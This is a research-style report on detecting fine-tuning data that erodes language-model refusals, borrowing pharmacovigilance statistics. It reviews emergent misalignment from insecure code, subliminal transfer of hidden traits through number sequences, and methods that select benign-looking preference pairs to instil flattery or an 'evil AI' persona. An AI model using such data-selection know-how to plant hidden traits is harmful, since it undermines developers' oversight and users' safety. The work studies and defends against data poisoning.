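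Random tie-breaking may explain why. The judge gave each example a whole-number score from 0 to 5, and when too many examples shared the score at the cut-off, the researchers chose among them at random. This process removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different parts of Tulu 3, including maths, programming, science and questions about tables. A random draw would remove about the same share of each part if nearly all these examples received the lowest score. That is a simpler explanation than the one Reddy and colleagues give for the similar rates for maths, which is that a judge detects only surface content.

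If so, the judge rated only about 5% of Tulu 3 as at all unsafe, and roughly three-quarters of the examples removed at the 20% level were chosen at random. The comparison at that level would then show that SimpleLoRIF can still rank examples when a content judge rates all the remaining ones as safe, but not that it is better at finding the worst examples.

### Removal rates as reporting ratios

The filter removed 20% of Tulu 3 overall, so it would have removed about 20% of each part if the score were unrelated to where an example came from. Each observed-to-expected ratio below is a part's published removal rate divided by 20%.

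| Part of Tulu 3 | Share removed | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | 54.2% | 2.71 |
| WildGuardMix (safety training) | 41.0% | 2.05 |
| WildJailbreak (safety training) | 39.4% | 1.97 |
| No Robots (instructions written by people) | 31.9% | 1.60 |
| FLAN (language tasks) | 22.1% | 1.11 |
| OpenMath (school maths) | 19.4% | 0.97 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 18.7% | 0.94 |
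| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 17.3% | 0.87 |
| Personas maths (word problems) | 17.2% | 0.86 |
| Aya (many languages) | 11.7% | 0.59 |
| PersonaHub (invented users' tasks) | 9.2% | 0.46 |
| NuminaMath (maths solved with Python) | 7.9% | 0.40 |

The hard-coded part has the highest ratio, but its 240 examples are only 24 prompts repeated ten times, and 54.2% is exactly 13 out of 24. Counting the copies separately would be like counting duplicate reports of one patient. If each prompt counts once, with 13 observed and 4.8 expected, the lower limit of the IC falls from 1.1 to about 0.4, which would still be a signal, but a much weaker one.

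More surprisingly, the filter removed about 40,000 examples from the two safety collections, which contribute 50,000 examples each and are intended to make models safer. These were around a fifth of all the examples it removed. Some were plain refusals, such as the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request" to a request about illegal pornography.

A refusal like this probably scores highly because of its subject. The gradient depends partly on the model's internal response to the prompt, which will be similar whether the answer complies or refuses. Subtracting an example's similarity to refusals from its score might have prevented this.

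Removing refusals from the training data could make a model less safe. Rosser and Lee tried to change seven behaviours of a small OLMo 3 training run by removing the examples most closely linked to each. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The main exception was refusal, which became less common after they removed the examples that seemed to teach it. SafeTulu still made models safer overall, so the refusals it kept may have been enough. Losing more safety examples might also explain why the benefit disappeared at 40%.

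### Error messages, word problems and Python functions

Reddy and colleagues then compared the removed and kept examples within each part of Tulu 3. They counted how often each word and word pair appeared in the two groups and calculated the log-odds, with a prior that pulled the estimates for rare words towards a shared background rate. The method comes from research on political language but is close to the IC with shrinkage. This may be the closest published research has come to a disproportionality analysis of fine-tuning data, although the "event" is removal based on a score, not a measured loss of refusals.

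They drew several features from the comparison and measured them in all the removed and kept examples. In one place they define their ratio as the removal rate for examples with the feature divided by the rate for that part of Tulu 3, and elsewhere as a comparison of removed with kept examples. The last column gives the removal rates each definition implies.

| Part of Tulu 3 | Feature | Published ratio | Implied share removed |
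|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Python error message | 1.71 | 13–14% |
| PersonaHub | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 | 15–16% |
| PersonaHub | Calculus or differential equations | 0.51 | 5% |
| CodeAlpaca | Discussion of software architecture | 1.75 | 27–30% |
| CodeAlpaca | Answer with runnable code | 0.89 | 15–16% |
| Personas maths | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 | 12–13% |
| OpenMath | Long repeating decimal | 0.36 | 7–8% |

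They identify tool-execution failures, narrative arithmetic and direct coding tasks as possible neglected causes of safety loss. In a typical tool-execution failure, the answer includes Python code that produces an error, followed by an acknowledgement of the error and another attempt. Narrative arithmetic means word problems solved by a chain of simple calculations, such as dividing a budget equally among five community centres.

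As with semaglutide, the choice of comparison group changes the result. The filter removed examples with Python errors more often than NuminaMath examples overall, but less often than the average Tulu 3 example, because it removed so little of NuminaMath. The same is true of requests for Python functions. There is no published ratio for narrative arithmetic, only the low ratio for algebra. If half of the Personas maths examples used algebra, the filter would have removed about 22% of the rest, barely more than average.

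Comparing examples within one part of Tulu 3 is a sensible way to control for differences in subject and format, much as Norén compared reports within age groups. It can show how the removed maths examples differ from other maths examples. But a developer deciding what to remove from the whole collection would have little reason to start with Python errors.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. This explanation fits the requests for short Python functions, but not CodeAlpaca, where the filter tended to remove discussions of architecture and keep answers with working code. Length explains only some of the pattern. Removed examples were at least 20% shorter than kept ones in six of the 11 parts of the training set they compared, but 11% longer in WildChat.

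### What the ratios can't separate

As with the lists in Alpaca, a high ratio may reflect how the score works rather than harm to refusals. This is likely true of language. The ratio for English conversations was 1.46 in WildChat and 1.73 in Aya, although other research has linked fine-tuning on other languages to a loss of safety. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's data may be unusually clean. But the SafeRLHF answers are in English, so English examples could score higher regardless of their effect on refusals.

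Whether an example is written in ordinary prose could explain several of the other ratios. The unsafe answers are mostly prose, and so are architecture discussions and word problems. The filter less often removed working code, algebra and long decimals, which aren't prose. Requests for Python functions don't fit this pattern, so it can't fully explain the ratios.

One could test this by scoring Tulu 3 against the safe answers in SafeRLHF. If the same word problems and English conversations scored highly again, their ratios would reflect SafeRLHF's style rather than harm.

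Reddy and colleagues did not test any of these categories by retraining, and they call the patterns "suggestive rather than established". They measured the lower ASR after removing the whole 20%, so it doesn't show which parts mattered. They propose removing only the NuminaMath examples with Python errors, training on the rest and measuring the change in ASR. A fair test would compare this with removing the same number of other NuminaMath examples at random.

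Goodfire has shown that tests of whole categories are practical. It studied preference training that made OLMo 2 7B more likely to answer harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Twenty language models had written the answers in the training data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, while removing all the data from the four worst models cut them by 84%. That experiment gives direct evidence against those four sources, a kind of evidence that removal rates for Tulu 3 cannot provide.

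## Insecure code and number sequences, where the text gives little away

A developer can count lists, Python errors and long answers before knowing whether they matter, because they are visible in the text. Counting is less useful when nothing visible in the examples relates to the harm. Researchers have studied two kinds of training data that come close to this: code with security flaws and sequences of numbers.

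### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The requests did not ask for flaws, and the answers did not point them out. The models learned to write insecure code, but when asked about other subjects they also gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that results from training on narrow bad data. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

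*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a login function that pastes the name a user types straight into a database query, so an attacker could type a command instead. A programmer or an automatic scanner could find this flaw, so insecure code does have a surface marker. But nothing in the function concerns violence or deception, so a filter for harmful content is unlikely to flag it.

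Counting flaws would also give misleading results. Betley and colleagues trained other models on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, and these models did not become broadly harmful. A scanner would find many flaws in both collections, although only one made models broadly harmful. The harm depended on the flaw and the request together, much as terfenadine's risk to the heart depended on whether the patient also took ketoconazole. A three-way count could detect this only if someone had recorded the purpose of each request.

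Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. A misaligned model may give harmful advice in reply to an innocent question, but the ASR includes only answers to harmful requests. A method that finds insecure code might therefore miss examples that weaken refusals.

### Gradients before and after the damage

Reddy and colleagues tested their gradient score on this problem before they filtered Tulu 3. They used 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones from Betley and colleagues. To get examples of the harm, they took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and asked them questions unrelated to programming. They kept only the answers that Claude 5 Opus judged clearly misaligned. They then scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients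 of those answers.

An AUC above 0.5 means that insecure examples tend to score higher than secure ones. To show what this means for a filter, the last column gives the estimated share of insecure code in the highest-scoring fifth of examples, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If the score were unrelated to security, this share would be 50%.

| Model used to compute the gradients | AUC | Estimated insecure share of the top fifth |
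|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after training on insecure code | 0.865 | 93% |
| Qwen, after training on insecure code | 0.604 | 63% |
| Qwen, before that training | 0.552 | 56% |
| Mistral, before that training | 0.431 | 41% |

A developer deciding whether to train on this data would have only the aligned models in the last two rows. Filtering out the top fifth with the aligned Qwen would remove about 1,350 insecure examples and 1,050 secure ones, leaving more than three-quarters of the insecure code. Using the aligned Mistral instead would remove about 1,000 insecure examples and 1,400 secure ones, slightly raising the share of insecure code in the remaining data.

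Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers appears only after the model has become misaligned. That conclusion is slightly too strong for Qwen. With 6,000 examples in each group, chance variation in the AUC is only about 0.005 if the examples are independent, so neither 0.552 nor 0.431 is pure noise. But the two values are on opposite sides of 0.5, so a developer would not know which end of the ranking to remove.

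A larger aligned model would not reliably solve this. In Qwen's coding models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

The researchers also scored the code against the other model's harmful answers. With Qwen's answers, the misaligned Mistral had an AUC of 0.832, almost as high as with its own. With Mistral's answers, the misaligned Qwen had an AUC of 0.247, so secure code outranked insecure code about three times out of four. With the aligned models, the results were close to chance, at 0.502 for Mistral and 0.535 for Qwen.

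An AUC of 0.247 means the score separated the two groups fairly well, but in the wrong direction. Something other than harm must have influenced it, perhaps the wording or length of Mistral's answers. The score had no comparison group, and He and colleagues had already found that similarity to harmful answers can mislead without one. Subtracting each example's similarity to the same model's harmless answers might help. It would also test whether Mistral's high AUC arose simply because the misaligned model had learned to produce both the insecure code and the harmful answers. Their gradients could be similar only because the model now assigned both a high probability.

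As it stands, the score is better suited to investigating a model that has already become misaligned than to warning of the problem beforehand. A developer could use it to help work out which collection was responsible. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between flawed code and harmful advice is more indirect than the one they used to filter Tulu 3, where gradients from a model without this misalignment were good enough to lower the ASR.

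The AUC also treats all 6,000 insecure examples as equally harmful, which they probably are not. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a related experiment in which training on one selected 5% of the harmful data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% produced them 20% of the time. A score with a modest AUC could therefore still rank the most harmful examples at the top, but checking this would require retraining the model.

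### Subliminal learning

An expert can see the flaws in insecure code, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data in which readers can find no sign of it. They gave a teacher model a trait such as a love of owls, for instance with the instruction "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The teacher then continued sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They removed any answers that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than before. They also found this effect, called subliminal learning, when the data was code or written-out reasoning, and when the trait was misalignment.

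van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other traits. They trained each student on 10,000 answers and compared it with a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. For a teacher that loved Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

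Training on number sequences also reduced refusals. Qwen originally declined to name a favourite politician in about 20% to 25% of its answers, and it declined less often after training on numbers from teacher models that expressed love for a politician. This shows that data without words can make a model decline less often, although a question about politicians is not a harmful request.

The effect varies widely. Ministral 8B showed almost none, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on the numbers meant to promote those animals.

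Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. If the two models share their starting parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The teacher is the base model plus a small change, and a student that imitates its outputs picks up some of that change.

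The theorem does not rule out transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in small Pythia models that differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, but it was much weaker:

| Teacher and student | Student runs that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those runs |
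|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The risk is therefore greatest for a developer who trains a model on text written by one of its close relatives.

### Counting the numbers

van der Weijden and colleagues looked for the trait in the numbers themselves. They compared 30,000 answers from a teacher that loved pandas with answers from control teachers. Some numbers were unusually common, mostly ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678, but they were about equally common in both sets. A simple classifier trained to tell the two sets apart had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

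That classifier judged each sequence separately, while a disproportionality analysis pools them. Suppose 10,000 answers each contain ten numbers drawn from 1,000 possible numbers, so that a typical number appears about 100 times. If the trait raised one number's count to 130, the lower limit of its IC would be just above zero and the number would be flagged. That number would help the classifier very little, because about 99% of the answers would not contain it. About ten of the 1,000 numbers would also be flagged falsely, by chance.

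Tang and colleagues tested whether such counts are enough to pass on a trait. They recorded how often each number came first in the biased teacher's answers, then took sequences from the original model and replaced every number with a random draw at those frequencies. This destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any connection with the prompt. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

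For some of the Pythia models, a developer could have found much of the relevant pattern by counting how often each number appeared and comparing the counts with those for the original model's numbers. This would have shown that certain numbers were too common, but not that they were connected to dogs or elephants.

In other models, how often each number appears matters much less. In earlier experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the teacher's numbers across all its answers largely stopped the trait from transferring. Shuffling leaves every count unchanged, so a table of these counts could not distinguish the data that passed on the trait from the shuffled data.

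The Pythia data also had conspicuously short answers, a side effect of the experiment. Tang and colleagues had trained their teachers to stop after naming an animal, and the teachers also stopped early when writing numbers. The typical teacher wrote about two numbers per answer, compared with 12.8 for the original model. Checking answer lengths would have flagged this data immediately, but for a reason unrelated to the preference. Length does not explain the result with artificial sequences, which kept the original model's lengths.

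### Likelihood under a different prompt

The model's probabilities are far more informative than the counts. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for the instruction that makes a collection of answers most probable. They prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data from a prompted teacher, the best instruction is the one the teacher received.

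Number sequences from Qwen teachers instructed to love one of four animals had an average loss per token of 0.516 with Qwen's default instruction and 0.410 with the teacher's real one. The difference of 0.106 means that the real instruction made each token about 11% more probable on average, which compounds to a factor of about 70 over a 40-token answer. The simple classifier found almost nothing in similar data, probably because it could not use what the model has learned about how each number depends on the ones before it.

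A developer would not know the real instruction, so the researchers built SALVE to search for it. SALVE first learns a "soft prompt", a list of numerical vectors that takes the place of the instruction and makes the data as probable as possible while the model's parameters stay fixed. It then has the model put the soft prompt into words. The model's first attempts are often generic, so SALVE builds the text a sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict the data.

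The instruction SALVE recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw examples of the data and proposed instructions over many rounds, never did. SALVE also recovered the trait from data that had hardly any effect on student models, including two Llama models. Its result is therefore a signal in the drug-safety sense, showing that the data contain a trace of the trait but not that training on them will change the model.

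SALVE needs only the model from before fine-tuning, so unlike the gradient score for insecure code, it could give a warning in advance. Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested it only on data built to contain a hidden effect and on random data as a control. If a dataset mixes several traits, a single instruction may capture only the most prominent one. The model also sometimes invents details. For example, an instruction recovered from data that promoted flattery included unrelated remarks about carbohydrates.

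Likelihoods can also score individual examples. Aden-Ali and colleagues start from an instruction s that describes a behaviour, and give a response r to a prompt p the score

log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

Logit-Linear Selection uses the probability without the instruction where the IC uses the expected count. For preference data, the score is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs.

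The explanation behind it is that a model's log-probabilities are approximately dot products:

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

Here ψ turns the prompt and response into one vector and φ turns the instruction into another. Most examples have no visible connection to the instruction, but nearly all correlate with it slightly, either positively or negatively. Choosing thousands with a positive correlation adds these small effects together. Aden-Ali and colleagues used this method with an instruction to respond in Spanish, selecting pairs from a collection that contained no Spanish. The model trained on those pairs answered in Spanish.

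Hu, Koyejo and Potts used the method, with instructions describing either extreme flattery or an evil AI, to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs from the public Tulu 2.5 collection. Training on the selected pairs increased the intended trait in the small model that had scored them and in four unrelated models. When they ran SALVE on the selected pairs, at least one of three attempts clearly described the trait for almost every model. On randomly chosen pairs, SALVE nearly always produced generic instructions.

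The score requires the developer to describe the unwanted behaviour first. This is a serious limitation when the trait is unknown, but a developer worried about refusals can describe a model that answers every harmful request. The kind of data is a bigger obstacle. Aden-Ali and colleagues warn that selection may work less well on ordinary fine-tuning examples, which are less varied than preference pairs and tend to push the model towards some other behaviour. These experiments also selected data to create a trait, and the filtering results for Alpaca and Dolly show that success at this doesn't guarantee that removing high-scoring examples will prevent one.

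### Features inside the model

A developer could count concepts that the model represents internally, rather than words or formats. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as criminality. Each feature is either active or inactive on a given text, so it would fit into a two-by-two table just as a keyword does.

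In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) grouped training examples by such features. Their data mixed ordinary opinions with misaligned ones. The features that contributed most to "evil" behaviour concerned conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, and most of the influence came from the misaligned half. Removing examples by feature also changed how evil the retrained model was. However, opinions are an easy case, because a careful reader could have noticed many of the same themes.

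For single examples, they compared gradient-based methods with one that uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a character trait. The persona vector score has the same form as DataShield's compliance shift, but uses a direction for "evil" instead of compliance. Both use the model's own answer as the reference. The persona vector score needs no fine-tuning, and scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with about 1,160 for a standard gradient method.

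The fast score worked well on bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, which are close in subject to the questions that test for evil behaviour. It was less reliable on maths problems with deliberate mistakes, and a simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer sometimes failed completely. Faulty maths is like insecure code in that the error is technical and the harm shows up elsewhere. Internal features may therefore be least useful on data where visible features also help little.

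A developer could instead look for features already known to cause misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares aligned and misaligned versions of four models to find the features that changed. Adjusting these features reduced misaligned answers to about 1% in the best case. This approach requires a misaligned model, so it could give advance warning only if the features found in one case also appear in the next.

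Number sequences are even harder to screen than insecure code. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no correlation between the hidden trait and the model's activity as it read the data. It did find a correlation between the trait and average gradients, but only when the researchers had biased the teacher by directly altering its internal activity. A count of active features would probably miss a preference for owls in a list of numbers, even though the preference is detectable in the model's likelihoods.

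Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the parameters after training instead. Their method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same base model separately on several collections from one teacher. The trait should change the parameters in much the same way each time, while the skills each task requires should vary. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the parameters and S measures how much the changes differ between collections. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions on which the collections disagree. When the researchers greatly amplified the estimated direction, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects, which revealed the trait without anyone having to guess it.

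STIFLE needs several collections from the same teacher and a training run on each. It also returns a direction even when the teacher had no hidden trait, so someone still has to amplify the direction and read what the model writes.

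## A reporting ratio whose expected counts come from an aligned model

Researchers have scored training examples by their likely effect on a model and have counted features within a training set, but nobody appears to have compared those counts with expected counts from an aligned model. The two designs in this section are this report's own proposals for doing so. Neither has been tested, and the counts in the worked examples are invented.

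Design 1 compares the answers in the training data with the answers the aligned model would have given to the same prompts. This takes little compute, but it shows only how the data differ from the model's answers. Design 2 measures refusals directly by fine-tuning the model many times on random parts of the data and finding which parts were present when refusals fell, which takes far more compute.

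### Comparing the training answers with the model's own

Suppose a developer has 50,000 prompts, each with a target answer. In Design 1 they have the aligned model answer every prompt k times. They then mark each answer, whether from the dataset or the model, for a long list of features, such as a numbered list, a personal anecdote or a stock phrase. The observed count is the number of training answers with the feature. The expected count is

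E = (number of the model's answers with the feature) / k

The training set stands in for drug X, the feature for the event, and the model's answers for reports on other drugs. DataShield's compliance shift also compares target answers with the model's own, but along a single direction that requires anchor examples. Design 1 needs no anchors because it searches thousands of features without assuming which ones matter.

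The tools for this already exist. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass each text through Llama 3.3 70B and use a sparse autoencoder to mark which of 65,536 features the text contains. To compare two models, they give both the same prompts and, for each feature, subtract the share of one model's answers that contain it from the other model's share. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a variation that counts only the features active in the answer itself.

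Subtracting shares favours common features. A feature that rises from 10% to 20% of answers gains ten percentage points, while one that rises from 0.001% to 0.024% gains only 0.023 points, although it has become 24 times as common. The IC would put the rare feature on the list too.

### Three invented features

The table gives the IC and its lower limit for three features, calculated with the formulas in *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*.

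| Feature of the answers | Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | IC | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare feature | 12 | 0.5 | 24 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| House style | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Harmful feature that the model shares | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0 | −0.03 |

Design 1 should work best on the rare feature, because the signal is strong and a reviewer can read all 12 answers in a few minutes. The ten examples that Qi and colleagues wrote to give a model an obedient new identity would produce a similar signal. If a developer found ten such answers among 50,000, and the aligned model never produced one, the IC would be 4.4 and its lower limit 3.3. This assumes that one of the listed features picks out these answers.

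The house style is also a signal, and a very precise one, but it may be harmless. Jiang and colleagues found a real case in Tulu 3's training data. They looked for pairs of features that occur together, using a relative of the IC:

normalised IC = IC / −log₂ P(x, y)

In a sample of 10,000 examples, this linked mathematical prompts to answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the answers. Tulu 3 learned the phrase and also used it on some programming questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never produced it. If that Llama model were the reference, the phrase's expected count would be zero and it would be a strong signal, although nothing suggests that it affects refusals.

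However, a reviewer can't safely assume that every house style is harmless. He et al. found that training a model on numbered lists weakened its refusals, although the format would have looked harmless beforehand.

Design 1 misses the third feature. If the aligned model already writes as many lists as the dataset contains, the IC for lists is zero, even if training on them weakens refusals.

How much this matters depends on whether a model can lose refusals by training on answers like its own. In an experiment reported in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a model trained on its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca ended up much less harmful than one trained on the datasets' answers. With Dolly's questions, one pass over its own answers made the model slightly safer, though longer training left it slightly less safe than at the start. This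 is good evidence for using the model as a reference, because most of the damage came from what was new to the model in the datasets' answers.

The remaining damage can build up over repeated rounds of training. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that lose safety when they train repeatedly on harmless data they generated themselves. Suppose a feature appears in 1,000 answers at first and becomes 5% more common in each round. After the first round, a comparison with the previous model would show 1,050 answers where 1,000 were expected, a difference too small to flag. After 20 rounds the count would be about 2,650, and a comparison with the original model would flag it easily. A developer who trains in rounds should therefore keep the original aligned model as the reference.

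### Sampling and near-zero expected counts

A drug regulator can't collect more reports on other drugs at will, but a developer can have the model answer each prompt as many times as their budget allows. More answers make the expected count more precise. Suppose the list has 60,000 features, each present in about 100 training answers and equally common in the model's own answers. The table shows roughly how many features would be falsely flagged.

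| Model's answers per prompt | False flags among 60,000 features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 |
| 10 | 900 |
| Unlimited | 700 |

Sampling ten answers instead of one removes most of the avoidable errors. The remaining 700 come from chance variation in the training data, which sampling more answers can't reduce.

Rare features are harder to assess because the model may never produce them. If a feature's true expected count is 0.5, the model has about a 61% chance of not producing it at all in 50,000 answers, which would make the raw ratio infinite. With shrinkage, 12 training answers and an expected count of zero give an IC of 4.6. If the feature appeared once in the model's answers, the IC would fall to 3.1. The feature is a signal in both cases, so a single answer no longer determines whether it is flagged.

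With ten answers per prompt, an expected count of 0.5 means that the model produced the feature five times in 500,000 answers. The true expected count could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.2. The formula for the IC's lower limit ignores this uncertainty, but the rare feature would still be a signal at 1.2.

Shrinkage is essential here, but it won't keep the list of signals short. Any feature found in at least three training answers and none of the model's answers is a signal, and a large collection will have many, including surnames, place names and spelling mistakes. The normalised IC that Jiang and colleagues used has no shrinkage, so it gives the maximum score of 1 to two features that each appear only once in a collection, in the same text.

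### Why other authors look unusual

Sampling more answers from the aligned model doesn't correct bias in the expected counts. With unlimited answers, the expected count would exactly reflect how often one model uses a feature under one system prompt and one set of sampling settings. That rate isn't a standard of harmlessness, and anyone who writes differently from the model will appear to overuse some feature.

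People write differently from models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found about half as many pronouns in essays written with language models as in essays people wrote themselves, so pronouns in human-written training data would have a ratio of about 2. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested used the past tense less than people did, so the past tense would probably have a high ratio too.

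Data written by another model can also have a strong style. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study in which GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. If GPT-4o wrote the training answers and the aligned model doesn't overuse them too, those words will be among the strongest signals in the data.

A large departure from the model's usual behaviour doesn't prove that an example weakens refusals either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that the gap between a model's initial refusal and the answer it is trained to give does not by itself predict a loss of refusals.

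Drug regulators met the same problem when they took expected counts from outside their databases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the European Medicines Agency expected vaccine makers to compare reported events with background rates in the population, according to *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such comparisons work, using American health records and insurance claims for several older vaccines. For 93 negative controls, which are outcomes that the vaccines could not plausibly cause, the study compared the frequency after vaccination with the frequency in the general population a year earlier.

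The method falsely flagged 20% to 100% of the negative controls, depending on the vaccine, database and adjustments. Adjusting for age and sex helped only sometimes, and 12 of 13 adjusted analyses still flagged at least 40% of them. The databases covered millions of people, so these errors came mostly from bias rather than chance. The method was much better at ranking outcomes, scoring those with a simulated effect higher than the negative controls at least 80% of the time.

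A developer could expect a similar result from Design 1, with a useful ranking but far too many features above zero. The vaccine study measured this bias on its negative controls and corrected for it. Suppose a developer has a set of features known not to affect refusals, and their ICs average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The house style's IC of 2.0 is then unremarkable, because about 16% of harmless features would score at least that high. The rare feature's IC of 3.6 still stands out, because fewer than 1% of harmless features would score that high, even allowing for its small count.

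In the vaccine study, this correction reduced false positives to the intended level, but the method then missed more real effects. Controls would also be hard to find. Clinical experts could judge which outcomes a vaccine can't cause, but nobody can yet tell by reading an answer which of its features don't affect refusals. A developer would first have to train on candidate features to find out.

### Masking and matched prompts

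An advantage of using a reference outside the training data is that the data can't mask its own unusual features. Suppose the 50,000 examples come from three sources, and a developer wants to know whether personal anecdotes are unusually common in the smallest source.

| Source | Answers | With a personal anecdote | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small source | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Essay collection | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
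| Everything else | 39,000 | 195 | 0.5% |

Compared with the other 49,000 answers, the small source has a PRR of 0.77, so anecdotes look slightly rare in it. The essay collection hides the signal, as statins hid venlafaxine's association with muscle breakdown. If the aligned model would include an anecdote in 0.5% of its answers to the small source's prompts, the expected count is 5 and the IC is 3.2, and the essays no longer affect the result. A model reference can also reveal a feature that every training answer shares, which no comparison within the data could do.

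Comparing training answers with the model's answers to the same prompts also removes differences in subject. Training answers to maths problems contain many numbers, but so do the model's answers to those problems. This resembles comparing a drug only with other treatments for the same illness, except that here the prompts match exactly.

Design 1 can't detect harm that comes from the prompts. The IC of a prompt feature is always zero because its observed and expected counts are always equal. Design 1 might detect something unusual about the answers to the maths questions that weakened refusals in He and colleagues' tests, but not that the collection contained too much maths. It also couldn't distinguish insecure code that a user had requested for teaching from the same code given without warning, because only the requests differ.

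### Training runs as reports

Design 2 fills in the missing event column by experiment. Suppose the developer sorts the 50,000 examples into 1,000 clusters of 50 similar examples and plans 80 training runs. They assign each cluster to 40 randomly chosen runs, so each run uses about half the data. Every run starts from the same aligned model.

Each run is then like a side-effect report, and its clusters are like the drugs the patient took. The event is a fall in refusals, which the developer must define before starting, for instance as an ASR at least 15 points above the aligned model's. Suppose this happens in 15 of the 80 runs, and one cluster has these counts:

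| | Refusals fell | Refusals did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **40 runs with the cluster** | 12 | 28 |
| **40 runs without the cluster** | 3 | 37 |

Refusals fell in 30% of the runs with the cluster and 7.5% of those without it, so the PRR is 4 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 13). The chi-squared is 6.6. The cluster meets all three original PRR criteria.

The IC would be a poor choice here, because the cluster is in half of all runs, so Norén's ceiling of 2 on the observed-to-expected ratio applies. With an expected count of 7.5, the IC is 0.6, with a lower limit of −0.3. The cluster would be a signal under the IC rule only if all 15 falls had occurred in its runs.

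### False flags among 1,000 clusters

A chi-squared of 6.6 would be fairly convincing if the developer had tested only this cluster. To see how easily it could arise by chance, one can use the score that Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports*, apply to drug combinations:

H = −log P(X ≥ x)

Here x is the number of events observed with the combination, and X is the number that would occur with it if the events were distributed at random. For a cluster with 12 of the 15 falls, P(X ≥ 12) is about 1%.

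About ten of 1,000 harmless clusters would therefore do at least as badly. The PRR criteria are looser still, since 11 falls against four gives a chi-squared just above 4. About 42 of the 1,000 would meet them.

With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a single harmful cluster would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less, which it would reach only if all 15 falls occurred in its runs. Tan and colleagues describe another approach for drug reports, in which analysts take the largest test statistic among all events and simulate how large it would be by chance. For Design 2, one could shuffle the 15 falls among the 80 runs many times and record the highest number in any one cluster each time. In about four shuffles out of five, at least one cluster would have 13 or more falls, so a cluster with 12 would not stand out.

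The cluster would reach the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold after about 200 runs if the shares stayed at 30% and 7.5%. But the cluster makes up only 0.2% of the training data in each run, so its effect is probably smaller and would take many more runs to detect.

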